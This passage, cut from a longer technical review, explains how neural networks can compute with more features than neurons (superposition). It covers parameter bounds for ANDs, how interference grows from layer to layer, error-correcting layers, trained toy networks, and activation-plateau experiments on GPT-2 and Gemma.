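3. If the network has a fixed number of layers, each with a d-by-d weight matrix and a fixed number of bits per weight, its parameters hold only on the order of d² bits.
4. So d² must be at least of order m′ log m′, and d at least of order √(m′ log m′).

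For a million ANDs, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that takes 1.16 million weights, or one square matrix with about 1,075 rows. Storing a million features takes about 20 dimensions times a constant that depends on how much overlap is tolerable.

A network that sometimes makes mistakes needs nearly as many parameters as one that makes none. Adler and Shavit prove this by treating the parameters as a message. Alice picks one of the functions and sends Bob the parameters that implement it. Bob runs the network on every test input to identify the function. If the network is wrong on a fraction of the inputs, Alice picks only from functions that differ from one another on more than twice that fraction, and Bob chooses the one closest to the network's outputs. As long as the fraction is below one half, enough functions remain to keep the bound at m′ log m′ bits.

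If the list contains only a small share of all possible pairs, turning on two random inputs usually leaves every output at 0, so a network that always outputs 0 would score almost perfectly. Adler and Shavit therefore test only the m′ input vectors that turn on exactly one listed pair.

Adler and Shavit also show how to build a network that comes close to the bound, with about √m′ log m′ neurons in each of a fixed number of layers. The universal AND gives each input its own random set of neurons and computes the AND of a pair where their two sets overlap. Adler and Shavit's main technique instead gives each output its own random set and connects both of its inputs to the whole set. This works well when each input feeds few ANDs, since it then switches on few sets. For inputs that feed more than about m′^(1/4) of the ANDs, they go back to giving each input its own set. Lists of ANDs that mix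 the two kinds of input need further techniques. Thresholds remove the leftover noise, so the answers are exact and such layers can follow one another.

The construction assumes that at most two inputs are on. Allowing up to k active inputs multiplies the resources required by a factor of order k·2^k·log m. When k is 10, k·2^k is 10,240.

### What the counting argument leaves out

The bound applies to a design that must handle a whole family of tasks, so a network built for a single list of pairs may be much smaller. The bound also depends heavily on whether the order of the outputs is fixed. If they may appear in any order, the factor m′! disappears, and when the list contains a fixed share of all possible pairs, the bound drops from m′ log m′ bits to about m′. Converting bits to neurons requires further assumptions about precision, depth and the shape of the matrices.

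A trained language model is a single function, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Adler and Shavit suggest how it might apply indirectly. If training the same architecture on differently shuffled copies of a text always gave substantially different models, the architecture would need enough parameters to represent all of them. They don't prove that training on shuffled copies has this effect.

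According to Shi and colleagues, the universal AND can be smaller than the bound seems to allow because it computes one fixed collection, all the pairs, so its weights don't have to encode a choice. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and √(m′ log m′) is about 3,100, while the √m in the theorem for superposed inputs is only about 32 (leaving out constants and other factors in both cases). Shi and colleagues also rule out the explanation that one result is approximate and the other exact, since thresholding makes an approximate reading exact if its error is below ½.

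Getting particular ANDs in a particular order from the universal layer requires encoding that choice in the readout, a table with one row of d numbers for each AND. The table has room for m′ log m′ bits even when d is small, so the bound on bits holds for both designs. The bound on neurons does not apply to the universal layer, because it assumes that all the parameters are in d-by-d matrices, and Hänni and colleagues don't count the readout towards the width of their layer. A transformer has no separate readout table, so the ANDs must be read out using the weights of its next layers. With on the order of d² weights, those layers can read out only some of the ANDs.

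## How interference passes from layer to layer in a deep network

In a deep network, one layer's results are the next layer's inputs. If those results contain interference, the next layer computes on slightly wrong values and adds interference of its own. Whether the errors stay small depends on how much interference each layer removes.

### Copying 100,000 features through several layers

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result, and reuses the earlier figures of m = 100,000 features in d = 4,096 dimensions, with k = 100 features on at strength 1. At every layer, the network reads each feature, rounds the reading to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, and writes the result along a new set of random directions. The network only copies the features forward, so without errors the same 100 features would be on at every layer.

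Li and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian random directions, the readings of inactive features are independent of one another once the activation's length is fixed, so the number of false activations usually stays close to its average.

At the first layer the noise is again 0.16, and about 69 inactive features pass the threshold, which is 3.2 standard deviations from 0. The second layer therefore starts with 169 features on. This raises the noise to 0.20, which puts the threshold only 2.5 standard deviations from 0, and another 685 inactive features pass. Nearly all of the first 69 stay on, because a false feature rounded to 1 is indistinguishable from a real one. The third layer starts with about 850 features on and ends with some 14,000 false ones. It also loses about 14 of the 100 real features.

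| Layer | Features wrongly on, k = 100 | Features wrongly on, k = 50 | Noise without rounding, k = 100 | Noise without rounding, k = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 750 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 14,000 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

With 50 features on, the threshold is 4.5 standard deviations away, and each of these layers adds on average less than one false feature. But false features persist, and each one makes the next slightly more likely. If every count equals its average, about 4 features are wrongly on after 10 layers, 25 after 20 layers and nearly 3,000 after 24. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts the initial error rate, counting both false and lost features, to about one error per hundred layers.

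Without rounding, each layer passes on every reading at its measured strength. With k = 100, the noise in a single inactive feature is small at first, but the squared strengths of all 99,900 inactive features add up to about 2,440, compared with 100 for the active features. The noise in each reading grows by a factor of about √(1 + m/d), or 5, at every layer, and by the second layer it is nearly as large as the signal.

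Better linear readouts would barely reduce the cross-talk. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the earlier lower limit on average squared overlap applies to any linear readouts that report each feature at its full strength, not only those along the features' own directions. In this example, optimising the readouts could lower the typical cross-talk per active feature from 0.0156 to 0.0153. Removing more requires a nonlinear step such as rounding.

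The example optimistically gives every feature its own rounding unit, which requires 100,000 units per layer. A typical MLP of this width has only about 16,000 neurons. When features also have to share the neurons that process them, the sharing adds another source of noise.

### Many small networks inside a large one

*Circuits in Superposition* (2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a way to run many small networks, called circuits, inside one large network. With the universal AND, a layer can share neurons between simple logical operations, and this design extends the idea to circuits that compute anything. The large network contains T circuits, and at most k of them receive a nonzero input at any one time. If each circuit has c neurons per layer, a layer of the large network has to represent m = Tc values with fewer than m neurons.

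The 2024 design has a residual stream, and each layer works as follows:

1. Each circuit has its own randomly chosen subspace of the residual stream, from which it reads its input.
2. Each circuit neuron has several copies among the large network's neurons. The number of copies grows with the logarithm of the layer's width, and each large neuron holds copies from many circuits.
3. The network averages the copies to recover the circuit neuron's value, applies the circuit's output weights and writes the result back to the circuit's subspace.

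Interference has two sources. First, the circuits' subspaces overlap, so a circuit whose input should be zero receives a small part of the active circuits' output. Second, circuits share neurons, so some copies of a neuron take the wrong value when two circuits are active together. Averaging makes the second error vanish in very wide networks, leaving subspace overlap as the main problem.

Apollo Research concluded that the large network needs about kTn parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of parameters in one circuit. The number of circuits would then grow with the network's number of weights, not its number of neurons. It could hardly grow faster, by a counting argument like the one for lists of ANDs.

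The argument is meant to show by induction that if the activation entering a layer is correct apart from a small error, so is the activation leaving it. The equation for a layer's input includes a term for the error inherited from the previous layer, but the noise estimate covers only new interference from the k active circuits. A commenter who redid the calculation got the same noise for one layer but found that it grew too much from layer to layer. In August 2025, Apollo Research added a note saying that some of the mathematics was wrong but that the broad conclusions had changed little, and linked to a corrected version.

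### Why the largest errors first appear at layer 2

The corrected design drops the residual stream, so each layer's output replaces the previous activation. It copies each circuit neuron to S of the layer's d neurons, chosen so that any two neurons from different circuits share at most one. It also reshuffles the assignment at every layer, because otherwise the same circuits would keep interfering with each other and their errors would add up faster.

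The error develops in three steps, leaving out constant factors:

- At layer 1, the active circuits leak into other circuits through shared neurons. The typical error is √(kc/d) in an idle circuit and √((k − 1)c/d) in an active one, which only the other active circuits can disturb.
- At layer 2, the idle circuits' weights act on the leaked values, and some of the results land on neurons that active circuits use. Only k circuits caused the leak, but nearly all T circuits can send it back. This multiplies the error by √(Tc/d), so the active circuits now have an error of (c/d)√(kT).
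- Each later layer returns a similar amount of noise to the active circuits. These contributions are roughly independent, so their variances add, and the error at layer l is (c/d)√((l − 1)kT).

The 2024 calculation left out the second step. An idle circuit's values are zero, but its weights remain in the large network's weight matrix and still act on any input that reaches them.

In an invented example, a large network with 10,000 neurons per layer contains 10,000 circuits of 10 neurons per layer each, and 5 of the circuits are active. Together, the circuits have ten times as many neurons per layer as the network. The formulas give an active circuit an error of 0.06 at layer 1, 0.22 at layer 2 and 0.45 at layer 5, relative to values of about 1. If only one circuit is active, it has no error at layer 1. An experiment with a single computing layer therefore lacks the main source of noise in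 a deep network, unless the experimenter adds noise to the inputs to imitate it.

The noise in idle circuits stays at about √(kc/d) only because the design assumes that a small disturbance doesn't switch an idle circuit on. A neuron that no active circuit uses then has an input of zero or less, so its ReLU outputs exactly zero. Without this suppression, the error would grow by a factor of √(Tc/d) per layer. Tc equals m, the number of values, so this factor is √(m/d), essentially the growth rate in the example without rounding.

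Neurons that active circuits use must pass the signal, and they pass noise along with it. The design limits how much noise gets through by giving each circuit only a small fraction of the neurons. Newgas notes that such constructions generally rely on sparse weights to keep irrelevant inputs away from each neuron.

About 20% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 are active on a given input, well above what this design would produce. GPT-2 could still suppress noise in the same way, because pairs of active neurons can also do this. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is constant for every x above 1, where both neurons are active, so small errors in x have no effect there.

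For every circuit to work on every input, there can be at most about d²/(k²c²) circuits, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the width d therefore allows only four times as many circuits, whereas storage capacity grows exponentially with d.

### A numerical test with rotations

A test of these formulas uses a network with hand-set weights, 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, once per layer for five layers. Each circuit has four neurons per layer, so the network has to represent 2,228 circuit neurons in each layer, a little over two for each of its own neurons. Each circuit neuron has six copies.

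A plain rotation turns a small input into an equally small output, so an idle rotation circuit would pass noise on. To prevent this, each circuit also carries an indicator that is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is idle, and rotates its vector only if the indicator is on. Two of the four neurons compute the indicator for the next layer with the step function

ReLU(2x − ½) − ReLU(2x − 1½),

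which is 0 for any x below ¼ and 1 for any x above ¾. An error of less than ¼ in the indicator therefore disappears at the next layer. The vector has no such protection because any direction is a legitimate value.

The vectors have length 1, so an error of 1 is no better than ignoring the input and guessing the average vector, which is zero. The average error stayed below 1 for four rotations with one active circuit, and for three rotations with two or three active circuits. In the worst case, the error stayed below 1 for only two rotations with one active circuit, and for one rotation with two. With three active, at least one circuit had an error of at least 1 on the first rotation for some input.

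The formulas worked well while the errors were small but increasingly underestimated them in later layers. For one active circuit, the version with constants for this test predicts a typical error of about 0.17 after five rotations, but by then the measured error was as large as that of a guess. The cause is the same kind of runaway growth as in the example with 100 active features. Once noise pushes an idle circuit's indicator past ¼, the circuit starts to switch on and lets more noise through its neurons, and this noise switches on other circuits.

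The predictions were good when T(c/d)² was below about 0.004. For circuits of four neurons in a layer of 1,000, that is fewer than about 250 circuits, the number that would fit without sharing any neurons. So at this size, the formulas are reliable only where superposition offers no advantage. The number of circuits allowed by this cutoff grows with the square of the width. If the same cutoff applies at a width of 10,000, it allows about 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing.

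These results make it harder to explain how language models memorise so many facts. The designers speculate that looking up a fact may take only a few layers, which gives errors fewer layers to accumulate over, and that many lookups aren't independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so the same neurons could handle both. A model might then need far fewer separate circuits than the number of facts it knows.

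### Layers that only remove errors

The rotation network suppresses noise while it computes, but none of its layers are devoted to removing errors. Hänni and colleagues add such layers to a network that computes on on-off features. A correction layer takes in readings that are each slightly wrong and produces a cleaner encoding of the same features:

1. Assign each feature to a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign of +1 or −1 for each neuron.
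2. Have each neuron add up the readings of all the features assigned to it, multiplied by their signs. Without noise the sum would be a whole number, and usually 0 because few features are on.
3. Round the sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. The rounding function looks like a staircase and is flat within ⅓ of each whole number, so it removes any error smaller than that. It takes eight ReLUs to build.
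4. To read a feature, multiply the values of its neurons by their signs and take the average.

Rounding removes all the noise if the noise in every sum is below ⅓. The new encoding then adds interference of its own, because two active features may share a neuron. The resulting error in each reading is about √(k/d) times a logarithmic factor. Rounding also introduces an error if three or more active features share a neuron and their sum is below −2 or above 2. Hänni and colleagues choose sets small enough to make this rare.

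Each neuron adds up about m/√(dk) readings. If each reading has an error of typical size ε with a random sign, the error in the sum is about ε√(m/√(dk)). For a fixed k, this stays small as long as ε is well below d^(1/4)/√m. Readings from superposed features have errors of at least about 1/√d, so the layer can clean them only if m is less than about d^(3/2), which means the width d has to grow at least as fast as m^(2/3).

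For 100,000 features, 4,096 dimensions are too few, even though m^(2/3) is only about 2,150. With 50 features on, each neuron adds up about 221 readings with a noise of 0.11 each, so the noise in the sum is 1.6. With only one feature on, it would be 0.62, still well above ⅓. As with the universal AND, the outcome at this size depends on constants and logarithmic factors that the formula leaves out.

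Hänni and colleagues use these layers to build deep networks. They prove that a neural network with 2L layers can reproduce a logical circuit with L layers of m gates each, where L may be any fixed power of m. The network alternates layers that compute with layers that correct errors. For inputs that keep at most k values on at every layer, the network needs a width of order m^(2/3)k², ignoring logarithmic factors, and may fail on a negligible fraction of these inputs.

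The correction layers therefore double the depth. The width also grows quickly with the number of active features. For m = 100,000 and k = 50, m^(2/3)k² is about 5.4 million, many times more than one neuron per gate would require. By this formula, the construction uses fewer neurons than that only if k is below m^(1/6), about 7 here, though the omitted factors could change this threshold considerably.

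The proof by Hänni and colleagues is incomplete. They give a separate argument for the correction layer, but they only sketch the proof for the deep network, which combines that layer with the layers that compute ANDs. The appendix also contains working notes, including a reminder to check whether a bound is correct. The general approach doesn't depend on this proof alone, since the layers that Adler and Shavit construct also use thresholds to remove noise.

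Both approaches need features with a small set of allowed values. A correction layer can round a reading of 0.9 to 1 if the feature is either on or off, but if 0.9 is a valid value, rounding destroys information. In the rotation network, such layers could correct the indicators but not the vectors, unless the circuits used only a limited set of angles.

### Designs that avoid noise altogether

*Ping pong computation in superposition* uses a different approach when exactly one circuit is active. It divides the d neurons of a layer into d/c blocks of c neurons, each large enough for one circuit, and gives every circuit its own ordered pair of blocks. For example, a circuit assigned to blocks 3 and 8 starts with its input in block 3. The first layer of weights carries the computation to block 8, the next carries it back to block 3, and so on. Codes for the two blocks accompany the input and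 apply a large negative bias to all the other blocks, which keeps those blocks at exactly zero.

There are (d/c)² ordered pairs, so the network can hold that many circuits. Each weight matrix has one c-by-c section for every pair of blocks, and each section serves a single circuit, so circuits share neurons but not weights. Besides the d neurons in the blocks, the design needs about d/c more neurons for the codes, and two more layers to load the input and unload the result. The author tested an earlier version with 16,384 circuits of width 8 in a network of width 1,280, where 256 of the neurons held the codes. The test covered only one layer of computation, but further layers can repeat the step because the output has the same format as the input.

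The argument for such designs is that noise in the middle layers makes it hard to say anything definite about networks of realistic size. A neural network can enormously amplify a small change in its input, so a bound that allows for noise may contain huge constants. The author prefers networks that are exactly right with a known probability and fail completely otherwise.

*Neural networks learn Bloom filters* suggests that training can produce something similar to a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set in which each item switches on several bits. Such a filter never misses an item that is in the set but occasionally reports one that isn't. A small trained network behaved much like this, though researchers only partly understand how it worked.

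One commenter praised the ping-pong design as general and noise-free but questioned the task, because an input that can carry information about which circuit to run could also carry a binary description of that circuit's weights. The network would then need only a general-purpose emulator and wouldn't have to store any circuits. A real model would have to store that information somewhere. The commenter suggested fixing the input format to leave room only for a short code naming the circuit. The author agreed that this was a good argument against the setup and added that considering only circuits that are very deep compared with the network's width would partly prevent the trick.

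The design also doesn't extend directly to several active circuits. If two active circuits use different pairs of blocks, both pairs would need to be open, and the weights between the open blocks would then also run parts of other circuits.

### What the models leave out of a transformer

None of these networks has attention, which in a transformer also brings in interference from other tokens' vectors.

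The networks also lack normalisation, the step in which transformers rescale their activations, and this could change how errors grow. If each layer in the example with 100 active features rescaled its activation to the original length before reading it, the noise would stay at 0.16 and each layer would add only about 69 new false features. After three layers, about 180 features would be wrongly on, instead of 14,000. But rescaling would also weaken the real features, because they share a fixed total length with the false ones. About 19 of the 100 would be lost after three layers and 37 after four. The designers of the corrected circuits suggest that normalisation or attention might help reduce noise, but they haven't investigated this.

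Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the network doesn't have to copy every feature to new directions at each layer, as the example does. This avoids much of the copying noise, but errors persist in the stream along with the features. The corrected design can be adapted to a residual stream, but containing the errors requires placing the circuits differently.

The circuits in the rotation test all start at the first layer, run side by side to the last, and never exchange results. The input determines from the start which circuits are active. A transformer, by contrast, may spread a computation over several layers, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones. An error could then trigger the wrong computation as well as make the right one less accurate.

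## One hundred features and fifty neurons: does training find computation in superposition?

A hand-built network can prove that 50 neurons are enough to compute 100 functions approximately, but not that training would ever arrive at such weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a small network that seemed to do it. They wanted a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms, and two later studies have taken the network apart. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.)

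The network has 100 input features, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix maps each feature to a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. One MLP layer with 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds its output back to it, and the transpose of the same matrix reads off 100 outputs. The target for each output is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Since the residual stream already carries xᵢ, the MLP's task appears to be computing the 100 ReLUs.

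The baseline assigns one feature to each of the 50 neurons and ignores the other 50 features. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 0.083. The trained network's average error was about 0.06, and the error was about the same for every feature.

Braun and colleagues concluded that the network performs more computations than it has neurons. They suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, but they couldn't settle the question, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation".

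### A second task in the residual stream

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) showed that the MLP also had to cancel interference between features in the residual stream. In 1,000 dimensions, random directions typically overlap by about 0.03. Suppose features 3 and 7 overlap by that much, and only feature 7 is on, at strength 1. The residual stream then contributes 0.03 to output 3, which should be 0, so the MLP has to write −0.03 there.

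To cover all pairs at once, let W be the matrix whose columns are the 100 feature directions. The network's output is WᵀWx plus whatever the MLP contributes, and the target is x + ReLU(x). The MLP's own target is therefore

y = ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − WᵀW.

M has zeros on the diagonal, and its other entries are the overlaps with their signs reversed. Bhagat and colleagues could now drop the residual stream, train a plain 50-neuron layer on this target, and choose M freely:

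- With M from the original embedding, the plain layer reproduced the original results. A random symmetric M gave almost the same losses.
- With M = 0, the trained layer no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs.
- When they trained a layer with mixing and then continued training it without, its loss went straight back to the baseline. This rules out the idea that mixing merely helps training find a good solution to the ReLU task.
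- With random M of increasing size, the loss fell until the entries had a standard deviation of about 0.03, then rose again.

They also explained why the solution had seemed insensitive to sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained at, which hid a switch between two solutions. Networks trained with each feature active at most about 5% of the time spread their weights over all the features. Networks trained with each feature active at least 20% of the time handled half the features and gave the rest a roughly constant offset.

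A calculation that isn't in the paper suggests why an extra task would lower the loss. Consider inputs with one active feature. The layer has no biases, so doubling a positive input doubles every output, and a 100-by-100 table with one column per feature describes the layer's whole response to positive inputs. The outputs all come from the same 50 neurons, so the columns span at most 50 dimensions. Without mixing, the correct table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and any table restricted to 50 dimensions has a total squared error of at least 50. The baseline's error is exactly 50, so no choice of weights can bring the loss on these inputs below 0.083, whether or not features share neurons.

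With mixing, the correct table for positive inputs is I + M, which is stronger along some directions than others. A layer that passes the 50 strongest directions therefore loses less than half of the total. If M is random and symmetric, an ideal layer would pass those directions for positive inputs and output nothing for negative ones. Its loss falls to about 0.063 when M's entries have a standard deviation of 0.028. At larger standard deviations the loss rises, because the layer leaves out the growing mixing term on negative inputs. Both numbers are close to those from the trained networks.

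The weights fit this account reasonably well. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and write mostly within the 50 strongest directions of I + M, and that most input weights aren't negative. However, a layer they built by hand from M alone, with non-negative input weights, performed better than the baseline but worse than the trained network, and they don't claim to have found the full mechanism.

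The original loss advantage was real, but the baseline was for a different task. A score below 0.083 would have indicated shared computation only if the MLP had nothing to do except compute ReLUs. The even treatment of features wasn't good evidence either, since a layer that passes 50 mixed directions also gives every feature a partial response. Shi and colleagues point out that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars, but the disappearance of the advantage at M = 0 is hard to attribute to chance, because for very sparse inputs the 50-dimension limit requires it. The runs don't show whether a different training objective would make the same 50 neurons share the computation.

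### Changing the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tried this on the unmixed task, where the target is ReLU(x). Each feature is on 2% of the time, so an average of two are on per input. Under squared error, the network again learned 50 features and dropped the other 50. They then replaced squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones.

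The resulting network served all 100 features. Dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean measures how evenly it served them. This ratio is 1 when half the features have the same error and the other half have none. Training with squared error gave a ratio of 0.999, while exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046, with little variation between random starting points. The fourth-power loss of the solution that drops half the features was 28 times that of the trained network.

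The same 50-dimension limit helps explain the difference. Suppose one feature is on at strength 1, its own output is g, and the unavoidable leakage spreads evenly over the other 99 outputs. Each of them then receives about g/10 (the Welch bound again). In this idealised case, the errors summed over all outputs are:

| Loss | Serve 50 features, drop 50 | Share evenly, with the best g |
| --- | --- | --- |
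| Squared error | 0.5 | 0.5, at g = 0.5 |
| Fourth power | 0.5 | 0.006, at g = 0.82 |

Squared error gives no reason to share neurons among features in this case. When several features are on, sharing would also add interference, which a network that serves only half the features avoids. Fourth-power error strongly favours sharing. The best response under it is slightly weaker than the target, because lowering the response strength g also reduces leakage into the other 99 outputs. The trained network's responses to positive inputs had an average slope of 0.81.

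Sharing doesn't reduce the total squared error. At g = 0.82, the total is 0.71 in the idealised case, which is worse than dropping half the features. The network makes many small errors instead of failing completely on 50 features, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the outputs are for. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare squared errors feature by feature, but only on inputs where the feature is positive, so their comparison leaves out the leakage into outputs that should be zero.

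### The shared code and the transplant test

The input weights fall into two separate groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to only 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, a set that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the feature's codeword. Each neuron has large weights from 10 to 12 features. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the linear map that comes nearest to undoing them. As a result, each feature's output comes mainly from the neurons in its codeword.

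To check that the codeword identifies the feature, they carried out a transplant:

1. Turn on one feature, say A, and record the values of the neurons in its codeword.
2. Put those values on the neurons in feature B's codeword instead.
3. Apply the output weights and see which of the 100 outputs is largest.

For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, B's output was the largest. The choice of neurons, rather than the exact values, therefore determines which feature has the largest output. This is good evidence for the code, but the test uses one feature at a time and checks only which output is largest, so it doesn't measure accuracy when several codewords overlap on the same input.

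As a stronger check, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a network from the description and compared it with the trained one. They kept the trained codewords but set all the weights using three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for the rest, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. The loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Random codewords of five neurons, adjusted so that each neuron served equally many features and overlaps were small, did about as well (1.12 times). Without either adjustment, random codewords gave 1.90 times the trained network's loss. The loss therefore depends on how much the codewords overlap, but hardly on which neurons each feature gets. The remaining gap comes from variations in individual weights that the researchers only partly understand.

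When they restored the random 1,000-dimensional embedding but left out the residual connection, training found the same code. The misleading advantage arose because the residual connection carried the embedding's overlaps to the outputs, not because of the embedding alone. A larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, though they didn't check its weights for codewords.

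Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence on the loss in a separate set of 400 small networks. They calculated how many features can be on before a linear threshold must fail for at least one feature in some combination. In networks with twice as many features as neurons, training with a fourth-power loss gave a limit of about 4.5 with 50 neurons and 10.5 with 400. Under squared error, the limit stayed near 1. But untrained random weights reached 3.2 and 8.9, so much of the capacity comes from simply spreading features out. Training's relative advantage also shrank as the networks grew.

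### Sharing neurons under a squared loss

Squared error does not always prevent shared computation. The pairwise-AND networks that Newgas trained shared 1,000 neurons among 4,950 ANDs, although their loss was based on squared error.

Each neuron's input weights take roughly two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, this sorts the neurons into four classes. Newgas illustrates how they produce an AND with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on:

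| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying the result by 4 gives 0 in the first three rows and 1 in the last. Any third input that is on shifts these values, but each class contains many neurons, so averaging removes much of the noise. The circuit is dense because every neuron belongs to some class for every pair.

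Two training choices help explain why the networks shared neurons between ANDs. Newgas weighted the examples so that pairs with neither, one or both inputs on counted equally. Without this weighting, pairs with neither input on, where the answer is 0, would have dominated the loss because they are the huge majority. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. The penalty on one weight of 1 is ten times the total penalty on ten weights of 0.1, so weight decay encourages spreading a computation over many neurons. The networks still used the dense circuit when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron.

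The sharing also took little learning. When Newgas froze the input weights at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared. The learned two-valued weights lowered the loss by only a constant factor. With ten or more of the 100 inputs on instead of three, training began to find poorer solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions output 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs instead of computing their AND.

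### From toy losses to language models

Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. The loss is 0.7 when that probability is one half and 6.9 when it is one in a thousand. Like a fourth-power loss, cross-entropy penalizes large errors heavily, but it applies only to the final prediction. Features in the middle layers have no target values of their own, so we can't tell from the results for different exponents which solution a language model's MLPs would learn.

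The closest match among the small trained networks is the one in *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*. It was trained to minimize the KL divergence between the correct and predicted token distributions, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant when the correct distribution is fixed. This network too learned a sparse set of shared neurons for each token, which makes it more plausible that a language model's loss can produce such codes. However, the inputs were random sets of tokens rather than text, and the author says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

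The mixing result also matters for baselines in language models, where directions in the residual stream overlap too. An MLP that lowers the loss may be cancelling some of that interference as well as computing new features. Bhagat and colleagues could write down their layer's full target and set the mixing term to zero, but nobody can do this for a language model's MLP. The AND networks raise a similar problem for probes. Shi and colleagues note that suitable random layers already make every pairwise AND readable, so a probe that finds an AND in a language model may have found something that no later layer uses.

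## Perturbing language models to look for error correction

Deep computation on overlapping features needs error correction, because interference otherwise grows from layer to layer. If language models compute this way, their layers should suppress most small disturbances to an activation, but not a disturbance along a feature's own direction, because it is indistinguishable from a real change in that feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, call this feature-specific error correction. Researchers can look for it by disturbing an activation and measuring how much of the change reaches later layers.

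The rounding network with 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions illustrates how large the contrast could be. Moving an activation by ½ along an inactive feature's direction brings that feature to its threshold. A move in a random direction spreads over all the features and changes a typical reading by only 1/64 of the move's length. Ignoring the noise already present, a random move needs a length of about 7 to raise even the most affected reading by ½.

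### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tried this on GPT-2 Small. They rotated the last token's activation near the start of the model, keeping its length constant, and measured how the next-token predictions changed. They could rotate a real activation about 40 degrees towards a random direction before the predictions changed much. When they instead started from an artificial activation drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed as soon as the rotation began. They called the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

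They also reported that the plateau was shorter in the direction of another real activation than in a random direction, as expected if the model corrects errors. Heimersheim lost confidence in this second result after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that the size of the effect depends on how the comparison directions are built. For example, directions built by subtracting the original activation change the output more on average than directions built without subtracting it.

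The plateaus themselves are weak evidence about superposition. Lawrence Chan, one of Hänni's co-authors, commented on the 2024 report that any model that behaves correctly should have them. Many slightly different inputs should produce the same output, so a good model can't be very sensitive to small variations around real activations. Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model would be robust but not how its layers make it robust.

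Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. For prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For near-synonyms ("a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust"), the output changed steadily. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, and models with random weights had almost none. Results were similar in several other model families but not in Gemma.

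Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that produce this pattern. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the jump between them. Freezing the MLP outputs at their average over the whole path removed the plateaus, but freezing the attention outputs in the same way did not. A version of the model without its normalisation step also had plateaus, but it was fine-tuned from the original model and may have inherited them. The designers of the corrected circuits had suggested that attention or normalisation might help to reduce noise, but in GPT-2 Large the MLPs seem to account for most of the noise reduction.

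### Testing pairs of directions

An early signal that direction matters came from *Finding features in transformers* (March 2026). In three models, directions for language, programming language and gender broke the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions did. But a direction can be sensitive without the model treating it as a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore asked in June 2026 whether a candidate direction is more sensitive than mixtures of it with another candidate. Their main experiment works as follows:

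1. Run a five-token piece of web text through Gemma-2-9B and take the last token's activation, a, at layer 2.
2. Choose a direction and remove the part of it that lies along a. This leaves a unit vector u at right angles to a.
3. Replace a with cos α · a + sin α · |a| · u, which rotates it by an angle α towards u without changing its length.
4. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved from its undisturbed position.
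5. Repeat for 30 texts and take the median movement at each angle. The smallest angle at which the median exceeds a threshold is the plateau-breaking angle.
6. Do the same for a second direction, made perpendicular to the first, and for mixtures cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂.

Plateaus are clearest when many layers lie between the start and end points, so the two are placed far apart. The threshold is half of the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses, so both directions reach it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately.

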